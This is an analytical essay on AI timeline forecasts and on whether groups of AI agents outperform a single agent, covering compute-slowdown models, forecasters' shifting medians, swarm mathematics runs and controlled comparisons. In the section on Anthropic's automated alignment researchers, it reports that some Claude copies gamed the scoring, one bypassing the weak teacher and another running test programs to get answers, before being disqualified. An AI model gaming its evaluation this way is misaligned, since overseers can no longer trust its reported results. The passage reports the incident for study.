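Forecasters can partly predict one cause of a slowdown, slower growth in compute, because AI companies project their spending years ahead. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect METR's trend.

In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Companies improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows *r* times as fast as the compute for experiments, where *r* is the returns to research effort. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute, the result is:

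growth rate of horizon = *e* × (1 + *r*) × growth rate of compute

Here *e* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%, and the growth rates are logarithmic. Compute enters this formula twice, through larger training runs and through better algorithms, so halving its growth rate halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The paper puts *e* at about 0.45 and cites an estimate of about 0.95 for *r* at OpenAI. With those values, the horizon grows nearly as fast as compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes about 14 months to double.

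The formula requires *e* to stay constant. To check whether it does, the researchers compared large and small models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in compute but share training methods. A single slope fitted both families reasonably well across about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some flattening at the highest compute levels. Two families are limited evidence, and the researchers don't treat the test as decisive.

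Whitfill and colleagues based their projection of future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The 50% horizon would reach one month of work in 2029 on METR's old trend, but not until 2033 with the slowdown. At 80% success, the slowdown would delay the same milestone by seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

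If *e* declines as compute grows, as the flattening weakly suggests, the delays grow much longer, and the one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two. But GPT-6 Astra has apparently already reached that horizon, before the projected slowdown could begin.

The result depends most on the assumption that algorithmic progress depends only on compute, not on research labour from people or AI systems. This excludes a loop in which automated researchers keep improving software without more chips, and Whitfill and colleagues say that their forecast holds only until such a loop begins. Adding human staff to the model made little difference. With staff included, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the horizon by about 45%. But that calculation has OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, far less than the jump in labour that full automation would bring.

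Recent progress also poses a problem for the model. The doubling time fell from about seven months to about four, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic after October 2025. A larger *e* or *r* would make the formula fit, and slower compute growth would still reduce progress in proportion, but the ratio between the two has changed once and may change again.

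The higher starting point also shortens the delay. If the horizon's growth rate halves at the start of 2028, the one-year horizon arrives about two years late on the seven-month trend and about four months late on the 3.6-month trend.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its forecasting model, unlike Whitfill's, includes the labour of AI systems as well as compute.

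The model has three main milestones. An AI company reaches the first, the automated coder, when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It reaches the second, the superhuman AI researcher, roughly when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. This compares whole workforces, so a system with somewhat worse judgment than the best people could still pass if it made up for it in speed and numbers. The third is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

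The model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need and then simulates how quickly companies will reach that level. Slower growth in compute or in human research staff delays the milestone, while help from AI brings it forward. Lower returns to research effort would also delay it, because each year of research would add less to software efficiency. The AI Futures Project notes that the model already assumes growth in compute and human labour will slow over time. A one-year delay can therefore lead to a longer one, because compute and labour grow more slowly in the added year.

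The forecasters first used METR's time horizon to set the requirement for an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has huge weaknesses. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The forecasters added two other methods, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

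They prefer the uplift method. A simple version of it assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. The table shows what happens if one of his first two estimates is wrong.

| Present uplift | Months per doubling | Automated coder |
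|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 10 | Early 2030 |
| 1.04 | 5 | Spring 2030 |

The 3.5-month figure comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, corrected for the unusually large jump at Claude Mythos. The uplift of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study that METR considers biased downward, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound. A very low starting point would delay the automated coder about as much as a doubling time twice as long.

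According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead thinks automated coding may turn out to be limited by a factor unrelated to compute, "epistemics and alignment", which is roughly whether the systems reason soundly and do what their users intend. If these improve more slowly than technical skill, uplift could grow more slowly while benchmark scores keep climbing.

### How the medians moved

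The forecasters shifted to later dates during 2025, then to earlier ones in 2026. Eli Lifland's median for AI at the level of top experts went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. Corrections to the group's first model and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down contributed to the later dates. The next table gives medians from 2026.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
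|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the change in April. METR's new task set showed faster growth, and newly tested models stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone accounts for about six months of a shift of roughly a year and a half, so that part of the shift does not reflect faster expected progress.

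The change in November was larger and came within a week of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's figures that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by then. The forecasters tried several methods, and all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

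| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

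Research taste is the ability to choose promising directions and experiments. The February date moves later if the model also has to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because growth since May would then have been slower than in most of the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November.

The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because all but the first clearly depend on data about Anthropic or METR's interpretation of that data, and the first depends on the same recent acceleration. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total acceleration were only 1.3. AI's part would then be about 1.2, within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If the acceleration were that low, the report would give little reason to bring the dates forward. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and could not reach strong conclusions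 about why their model had been so far off.

If the forecasts are right about how much work remains, slower progress would not justify a much later date. By the first method, about ten months of work at the recent pace remained in November. If the pace immediately halved, returning to roughly its level before October 2025, that work would take 20 months and end in mid-2028. A critic who defends a date in the 2030s has to argue that much more than ten months of work remains, or that progress will fall well below its old pace.

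Such an argument would probably start with research taste. The August update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. METR's November tests on tasks without such answers gave less favourable results. If taste on checkable problems carries over poorly to choosing a research programme, the first method's starting point is too high.

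In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz also puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. He thinks forecasters are right to bring their dates forward and that many should have done so months earlier, but he worries that some are now overreacting.

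### Disagreements about pace and about the target

Published dates are hard to compare because they refer to different achievements. OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher under human supervision, which is less demanding than a superhuman AI researcher. It is also a goal, and a company can set a goal without believing it will probably meet it. OpenAI also cautions against reading its reports on research acceleration as a sign that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.

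In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. This milestone is far more demanding than a superhuman AI researcher, which has to master only one field, because AI lagging in a single occupation would be enough to delay it.

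The 2050 date is also conditional on general intelligence arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that condition, the chance that it arrives by 2050 is roughly 40%.

This panel and the AI Futures Project must disagree about the pace of progress, and probably about how much automated AI research would speed up progress in other fields. The panel's demanding definition doesn't explain most of the gap between their forecasts. The project's top-expert-dominating AI is about as demanding, and its forecasters give it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Some of the gap exists because the panel answered half a year before METR's report, and because the AI Futures forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

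Ord's expectation that progress will slow is compatible with a range of dates for research automation. Someone who thought automation was two doublings away could agree with him entirely and still expect it before 2029. At seven months each, two doublings take 14 months.

Naam and the other forecasters disagree largely about how far AI still has to go. He finds a 33-fold and widening gap between horizons on benchmarks and on OpenAI's real research tasks. Redwood Research judged that horizons on typical internal tasks at AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and saw no sign of a rapidly growing gap. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap equals 18 months of progress and a threefold gap less than six months. If they double every 12 months, the same gaps equal five years and 19 months.

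Disagreements about the time horizon needed to automate research matter more when progress is slow. Suppose one forecaster thinks 2,000 hours is enough and another thinks 20,000 hours is necessary. Their forecast dates differ by one year at the recent pace, but by more than three years if the horizon doubles every 12 months.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Marcus's spring 2024 essay is the best-known early claim of a plateau. Read as a forecast, it was wrong. By September 2026, the frontier on Epoch AI's index had risen about 39 points, more than it rose from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

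*METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, made a more careful forecast of slowing. Horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would likely return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. Ord's reasoning about the end of cheap gains is similar. Tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 3.6 months, the figure the press reported in November 2026. Growth had not slowed by then, so the forecast now depends on a slowdown in 2027.

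Forecasters who allowed for only a modest acceleration also guessed too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), and GPT-6 Astra reached roughly 40 hours in September. The miss looks smaller in calendar time, because at the recent pace the horizon grows from 24 to 40 hours in less than three months.

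*AI 2027* erred in the other direction on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February 2026 that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted. By July the preliminary figure was 75%. At that pace, a year of the scenario takes 16 months. Some of the scenario's political predictions did worse. It has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing compute acquisition by mid-2026, but Lifland and Kokotajlo saw no sign that this had happened.

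The result changed again in November, when the authors estimated that the AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the speed-up had been well behind the other measures, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of it at the start of the scenario. A change this large in one quarter may reflect a real leap, but it also shows how uncertain the estimates are. The authors were also grading themselves, although the scenario was specific enough for others to check much of the result.

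## What many agents add to one model

The forecasts mostly track what a single model can do, but a company can also run many copies of a model on the same problem. Some of the best-known research results of 2026 came from groups of agents, the largest of which had about ten thousand members. According to the fifth premise, useful work will need many agents until an automated researcher arrives. Testing this premise requires finding out what a group can do that a single agent with the same computing budget could not.

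### Ways to divide the work

A single agent can run for longer. It keeps one record of everything it has done, so each step can draw on all the earlier ones, and it doesn't have to coordinate with other agents. But it takes the steps one at a time, and its early mistakes stay in the record, where they can lead to more mistakes.

A developer can run several copies of a model and keep the best answer. If each copy succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* copies succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 10% chance per copy, ten copies have a 65% chance of producing at least one right answer. This helps only if a person or a program can recognise that answer.

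In another arrangement, a lead agent splits the job, hands the parts to helpers and combines their answers. The helpers work at the same time, which saves time, and each starts with an empty working memory, which saves computation. A model relates each new token to all the earlier ones in its record, so this part of its work grows with the square of the record's length. If a job has five independent parts of 100,000 tokens each, a single agent working through them in turn does about five times as much of this work as five helpers. But each helper has only the information the lead agent gives it, so a bad division of the job or a poor summary can spoil the result.

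Agents can also exchange results while they work, so one can drop an approach that another has found useless or build on another's partial success. But writing and reading each message uses tokens, and a false claim can spread through the group. The number of possible pairs grows from 45 among ten agents to about 50 million among ten thousand, so a large group needs subgroups or a central exchange.

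Extra agents can also review each other's work without seeing the reasoning that led to a mistake. But similar models tend to miss the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a study in which nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes. If each reviewer misses a flaw 30% of the time, nine independent reviewers would all miss it about once in 50,000 cases, but two would both miss it in 9% of cases.

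### The mathematics runs of 2026

In August 2026, a member of Anthropic's staff with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The hypothesis is that certain points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the model generated more than 600 ideas, coordinated about 60 subagents (agents that another agent starts) and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of these points lie on the line, up from a previous best of about 42%.

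Human mathematicians shortened the argument, and Lean, a programming language for proofs, confirmed every step. Another proof later reached the same figure by a different method. Chan and colleagues use an estimate of 500,000 tokens for a day's research. At that rate, the model wrote about as much as one AI researcher would in two months.

A proof of the full hypothesis soon superseded this partial result. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, who had worked it out with Claude, released it on 20 November. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs.

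Somebody still has to confirm that the statement the code proves is the Riemann hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, nobody outside the team had yet reported doing so, though the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct. Alpöge chose the approach. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". Understanding AI does not give the number of agents, so the proof does not show whether such a problem requires a large group of them.

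OpenAI's run on the Navier-Stokes equations in September used about 4,000 times as many tokens as its August run on the Riemann hypothesis. The Navier-Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI first had nearly 100 agents work for about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, then put about 10,000 agents on Navier-Stokes.

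About 88 hours after the first ones started, the agents reached a proof that the flow can break down. By then they had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

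OpenAI had different groups of agents explore different approaches. Its staff later used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them through new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance. Across all the problems OpenAI attempted, the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, more than half of them on problems other than Navier-Stokes. The figures for the successful run therefore leave out much of the computation used in the whole effort.

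Mathematicians have not finished reviewing the result. Those interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University.

In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* calls the mismatch unlikely to be fatal, because Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The result covers only the versions of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid.

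The closest comparison available is the work of Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had spent about a year on related problems with help from Claude and Codex. By mid-August they had proved that two other systems of fluid equations can break down. On the day Alpöge released his Riemann proof, the two posted a paper claiming that a fluid can break down under the Navier-Stokes equations with no outside force. By late November nobody outside the team had checked the paper, and it depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released. If the result holds, two people with AI help have gone further than OpenAI's swarm, but they took much longer, and by November they could also study OpenAI's proof.

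### The Purdue experiment

Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira of Purdue University tried swarms on more ordinary research. They gave agents in Claude Code and Codex a topic or a whole field, a collection of papers, software tools and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Thousands of agents took part over a few weeks, all on one machine. A fresh agent had to review every result, and agents running one company's model checked work done with the other company's model.

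In five theoretical fields, including optimisation and molecular thermodynamics, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers, 22 of them complete drafts. In the sixth field, catalysis, they proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments, which nobody has carried out. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, though the same usage would have cost more than $15,000 at the companies' metered prices.

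Most of this output still needs checking. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in what they had reviewed, but they say this does not establish how much of the rest is sound. Lean confirmed some of the proofs, but the two had not yet checked that the Lean statements match the claims in the drafts. They judge, from reading the work rather than from any measurement, that most of it is solid research of ordinary importance.

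If each paper or programme took three working days to review, one person would need more than seven months to review them all. At $500 a day, the review would cost about $80,000, over five times the metered price of producing the work.

One episode shows both how errors spread among agents and how a fresh reviewer can catch them. The agents reported certified results for 269 of 289 optimisation test problems. Before any person had looked at the work, another agent audited it and found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps, so certificates that had passed it could be worthless. The agents repaired the program, withdrew the claim and eventually certified results for 203 problems.

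### Nine copies on an alignment problem

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents worked on the problem of getting a weak AI model to teach a stronger one, much as people might one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The problem has a clear score, which is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as ideal training would allow.

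Two human researchers spent seven days refining known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, sharing findings on a forum and submitting ideas to a server for scoring. They reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

A good part of the gain came from variety. Anthropic had given each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and scored less than 0.7, a little under three times the human result. Prescribing a fixed workflow also badly hurt their progress. Gusev and Bernal Neira at Purdue likewise found that the elaborate tools they had built earlier worked much worse than a short prompt and freedom to choose what to do.

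The best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. But it led to no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

Some copies also cheated. One ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose the most common answer to each mathematics problem, and another ran test programs to get the answers to coding questions. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. A larger group makes more attempts, so it is more likely to find such loopholes.

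### Comparisons with a single agent

None of these runs included a comparison with a single agent on the same budget. One copy of Claude might have done as well with 800 hours on the alignment problem, though it would have taken more than a month.

Anthropic compared a group of agents with a single agent when it built a research tool in 2025. According to Epoch AI, a version with several agents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. It also used 3.75 times as many tokens, so the score per token fell by about half. Running searches in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. Speed is a clear benefit of having several agents, but the higher score could have come largely from the extra tokens.

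Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to remove this difference by giving single agents and groups the same reasoning budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and system type. The table gives the average success rates for a single agent and for a lead agent with helpers.

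| Task | Single agent | Lead agent with helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

Financial analysis divides naturally among agents, because one can read the news while another reads company filings, but the Minecraft tasks don't divide this way. A single agent made a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary.

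Agents that debated as equals did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks and web research. But across all the benchmarks and all four types of group, using a group lowered performance by an average of 0.3%.

Independent agents did worst overall, succeeding 37% of the time compared with 46.6% for a single agent. But the system joined their answers without comparing them, so this result is weak evidence about running several copies and keeping the best answer.

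The budgets were also less equal than they sound, apparently because they left out many of the tokens agents used to coordinate. Groups with a lead agent had almost the same overall success rate as single agents but less than a third as many successes per token.

That cost grows faster than the group. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of turns (rounds of reasoning and response) that *n* agents take:

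turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, ten agents take about 157 turns, while a single agent took about 7 in the experiments. The average budget was 4,800 tokens, which would leave ten agents about 30 tokens per turn. Kim and colleagues conclude that with a fixed budget, agents in groups of more than three or four have too few tokens left for reasoning.

A limit of three or four agents may not hold for a large research run. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes agents wrote an average of 13 million tokens each and sent a message about every 48,000 tokens. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, groups with a lead agent sent one roughly every 440 tokens. Coordination takes a far smaller share of the budget when agents work that much longer between messages. Kim and colleagues tested no group larger than nine and consider how larger groups behave an open question.

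*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also found that coordination overhead grows as agents are added, this time in building web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, and each agent added beyond that raised the total by more than the average used by the existing agents. This result covers only token use, so a larger group could still be worthwhile if it finished sooner or built something better.

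### Whether better models need fewer partners

If groups of agents mainly make up for the weaknesses of a single model, their advantage should shrink as models improve. Kim and colleagues estimate that groups stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This rule matched the results in 15 of 16 cases from the software and command-line benchmarks, although each case included only 20 tasks.

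The evidence for a general threshold is weaker than that figure makes it seem. The single agent scored on opposite sides of 45% in financial analysis, which had the largest gain, and Minecraft, which had the largest loss, but the two tasks also differ in how easily they divide. On command-line tasks, adding a lead agent made results worse even though the single agent scored well below the threshold.

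The effect behind the rule was also no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues accounted for correlations among results from the same benchmark. They still found that systems of all kinds do better on tasks a single agent does well, but that is a different claim from the rule.

A more direct test varied the size of the group. Groups running on Gemini 2.0 Flash improved with size up to seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, agents that debated as equals did best in smaller groups. This is consistent with better models needing fewer partners, but the comparison covers only two models.

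The formula for independent copies shows why what extra agents add depends on the task. The next table assumes four copies and a check that reliably recognises a right answer.

| One copy succeeds | At least one of four succeeds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 |
| 10% | 34% | 24 |
| 40% | 87% | 47 |
| 90% | 99.99% | 10 |

On a fixed set of tasks, the gain from using more agents first grows as the model improves, then shrinks until extra copies add little. But better models also bring harder tasks within reach, and a group may help most on those. OpenAI used its ten thousand agents with an internal model that it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios. A better model did not lead the company to use a smaller group, at least on the hardest problems.

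### Longer tasks and trained cooperation

Epoch AI expected in August 2025 that groups of agents would become almost universal as tasks grew longer. Splitting up a long task eases the problems of giving it to a single agent. One agent may take days, and the developer has to wait for the result before trying the next idea. A long record of its work also takes up a lot of computer memory and can confuse the model.

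Epoch AI considers two objections. Customers may prefer a cheaper answer to a better one, but Epoch AI thinks that programming and other valuable work will justify the extra tokens. Groups of agents also gain little when the parts of a task depend heavily on each other. Epoch AI believes that most economically important tasks can be divided, but calls the share an open question. But Kim and colleagues found that a lead agent with helpers brought a large gain on only one of six benchmarks. Research can only partly be divided, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

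Training could make cooperation between agents more efficient. In Anthropic's 2025 system, people wrote the instructions that fixed how many helpers to start and what roles they had, such as searching or adding citations. Epoch AI compares these instructions to the phrase "let's think step by step", which users added to their prompts until developers trained models to reason without it. It expects developers to use reinforcement learning to teach models when to start helpers, how to divide a task and how to avoid interfering with each other's work.

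By 2026, models were already making some of these choices. In the Purdue runs, agents started their own subagents throughout, and in the August run on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude coordinated about sixty. This fits the prediction but doesn't show that training for cooperation was the reason. Kim and colleagues used older models and did not tailor their prompts to each one, so their results may understate what models trained to work together could do.

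Speed is the strongest reason to use many agents. An agent that writes 40 tokens per second produces about 3.5 million a day. One agent would need nine days to write the 31 million tokens of the August run on the Riemann hypothesis, so the sixty subagents saved days at most. The 130 billion tokens of the Navier-Stokes run would take one agent about a century. If a better model could find the proof with a thousandth of the tokens, one agent could do it in just over five weeks.

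## Which comes first, automated AI research or the need for many agents

Whether OpenAI's Navier-Stokes run needed many agents depends on how long the company was willing to wait. The premise that useful work will need many agents before automated researchers arrive is ambiguous in the same way, so which comes first depends on how long a wait one assumes is acceptable.

### Three senses of "needed"

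The need for many agents can mean three things. In the strongest sense, no single agent could do the research, however much time and computation it had. In a weaker sense, one agent could do it, but a group would finish sooner or cost less. In the third sense, many agents are already at work, and the hazards of their interactions call for safety research whether or not anybody had to use a group.

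The claim that many agents are necessary is easily confused with the claim that they are more efficient. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), researchers learned from harder problems that even a very capable agent could not "efficiently handle every aspect" of a complex job alone. The word "efficiently" makes this the weaker claim, that groups are more efficient. The guide also lists the speed of parallel work as an advantage, which again supports only the weaker claim.

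To show that a group of agents is indispensable, researchers would need a task that the group completes and a single agent with the same computation does not. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends comparisons at equal computation and cites a study in which single agents matched or beat several kinds of group on multi-step reasoning questions when both had the same number of reasoning tokens. According to the review, groups are easiest to justify when their members really differ, for example in permissions or owners. Two companies that won't share their data may each need their own agent, however good the models become. A company automating its own AI research has much less need to separate agents this way, because it can give one agent access to nearly everything.

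The need for many agents has already come before automated AI research in the sense that concerns hazards. For example, the faulty checking program in the Purdue runs undermined the work of every agent that relied on it. Companies also already use groups of agents to save time. The order remains open only for the strongest sense of need, and none of the controlled comparisons so far covers a whole AI research project.

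### The patchwork argument

Tomašev and colleagues argue that general ability may appear first in a network of agents. Individual models can solve very hard tasks yet make mistakes on easy ones. Agents also differ because developers give each one tools and instructions for a particular field, often at the expense of others. Standard communication protocols let an agent find another with the skill it lacks. A dense enough network could then handle almost any task, perhaps without a central coordinator. A better method of assigning tasks could make this happen suddenly.

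General intelligence could emerge unnoticed in a group of AI agents, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for tasks that groups routinely solve but no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They would also count, in a weaker sense, a network of agents that hires people for narrow jobs, as long as the agents set the objectives.

Part of this case has weakened since they made it in December 2025. They cited the fact that most models had time horizons below three hours as evidence that single agents fall short, but GPT-6 Astra's is reportedly about 40 hours. Their cost argument has held up better, because a business with simple tasks will still prefer a cheap specialist. An AI company has less reason to economise on the model that does its research, though, so the cost argument for many agents is stronger in the wider economy than in AI research.

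The timing also depends on how businesses adopt agents. Tomašev and colleagues compare the spread of agents to that of electricity, which brought companies little benefit until they reorganised. If connecting agents to each other and to existing businesses remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will emerge later. Slower progress in frontier models would delay automated research, but it wouldn't by itself make the patchwork arrive sooner.

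### Testing the case against one large model

Liao and colleagues go further and argue that general intelligence requires systems of many agents. In their formulas, a single model trained on *N* examples has an error of *N*^(−1/*D*), while *K* specialists have an error of *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*). Here *D* is the number of dimensions in the whole problem and *d* is the much smaller number in one task, so the specialists' error falls faster as *N* grows.

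The comparison is unfair to the single model. Liao and colleagues assume that each task's examples lie on a low-dimensional surface inside a much larger space, like points on a sheet of paper in a room. Each specialist learns only the surface for its own task, while the single model has to learn the whole space "in the absence of structural assumptions", even though all its examples come from those same surfaces.

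A simple learner shows that this makes the difference. Suppose one program answers each question by copying the answer to the most similar example it has seen. With *N* examples divided evenly among *K* tasks, the nearest example on the right sheet is typically about (*N*/*K*)^(−1/*d*) away. If answers vary smoothly and contain no noise, the error shrinks at that rate too, which is the paper's rate for each specialist. The program needs no specialists or router if the sheets are far enough apart that the most similar example belongs to the right task.

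The paper also calls the specialists' advantage exponential. The amount of data a learner needs does grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but for a given problem the advantage grows only as a power of *N*, and the factor *K* reduces it. For example, if *D* = 20, *d* = 5, there are ten specialists and all the constants are 1, then with a million examples the single model's error is 0.50 and the specialists' is 0.63. The specialists do better only with more data. With a billion examples, the errors are 0.35 and 0.16.

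Liao and colleagues claim that there is a best number of agents, because one part of their error bound decreases as *K* grows and another part increases. As they write it, the part that is supposed to decrease is *K* × *C* / *N*^(1/*d*), where *C* is a constant, and this also increases with *K*. The bound is therefore lowest at *K* = 1, a single agent. The claim could still hold if dividing the work more finely lowered *d*, but the bound treats *d* as fixed.

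Even if the derivation were repaired, it would not show that many agents are needed. Some language models are mixtures of experts, in which a router inside one network sends each input to a few specialised parts. Liao and colleagues place these models in the same mathematical category as their routed agents, so a developer could get the same advantage inside a single model. They reply that agents can also use tools, reason over many steps and form more complex networks. But a single agent can also use tools and reason over many steps, and the paper has no experiments showing what the more complex networks add.

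### The case for one strong model

Those who expect a single model to come first can cite *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025), in which Gao, Li and colleagues took group methods that had worked well with an early ChatGPT model and ran them on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table gives scores for one agent and for a group on two programming tests and a set of school mathematics problems, and the share of the single agent's errors that the group removed.

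| Test | ChatGPT, one agent and group | Errors removed | Gemini, one agent and group | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.0%, 87.7% | 63% | 90.2%, 93.2% | 31% |
| MBPP | 52.2%, 68.2% | 33% | 79.6%, 80.8% | 6% |
| GSM8K | 77%, 85% | 35% | 93.8%, 94.6% | 13% |

Gains in percentage points had to shrink as scores approached 100%. But the share of errors removed, which didn't have to shrink, also fell by more than half on every test.

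Gao and colleagues attribute this to the hardest part of each task. Some agent has to do that part, and if the model can't, dividing up the rest doesn't help. If the model can do it, one agent can usually do the whole task. In about 80% of their test cases, a single agent and a group either both succeeded or both failed. The AIME mathematics contest was an exception. Groups did consistently better there, but they also wrote 11 times as many tokens, so one agent might have done as well by thinking for longer.

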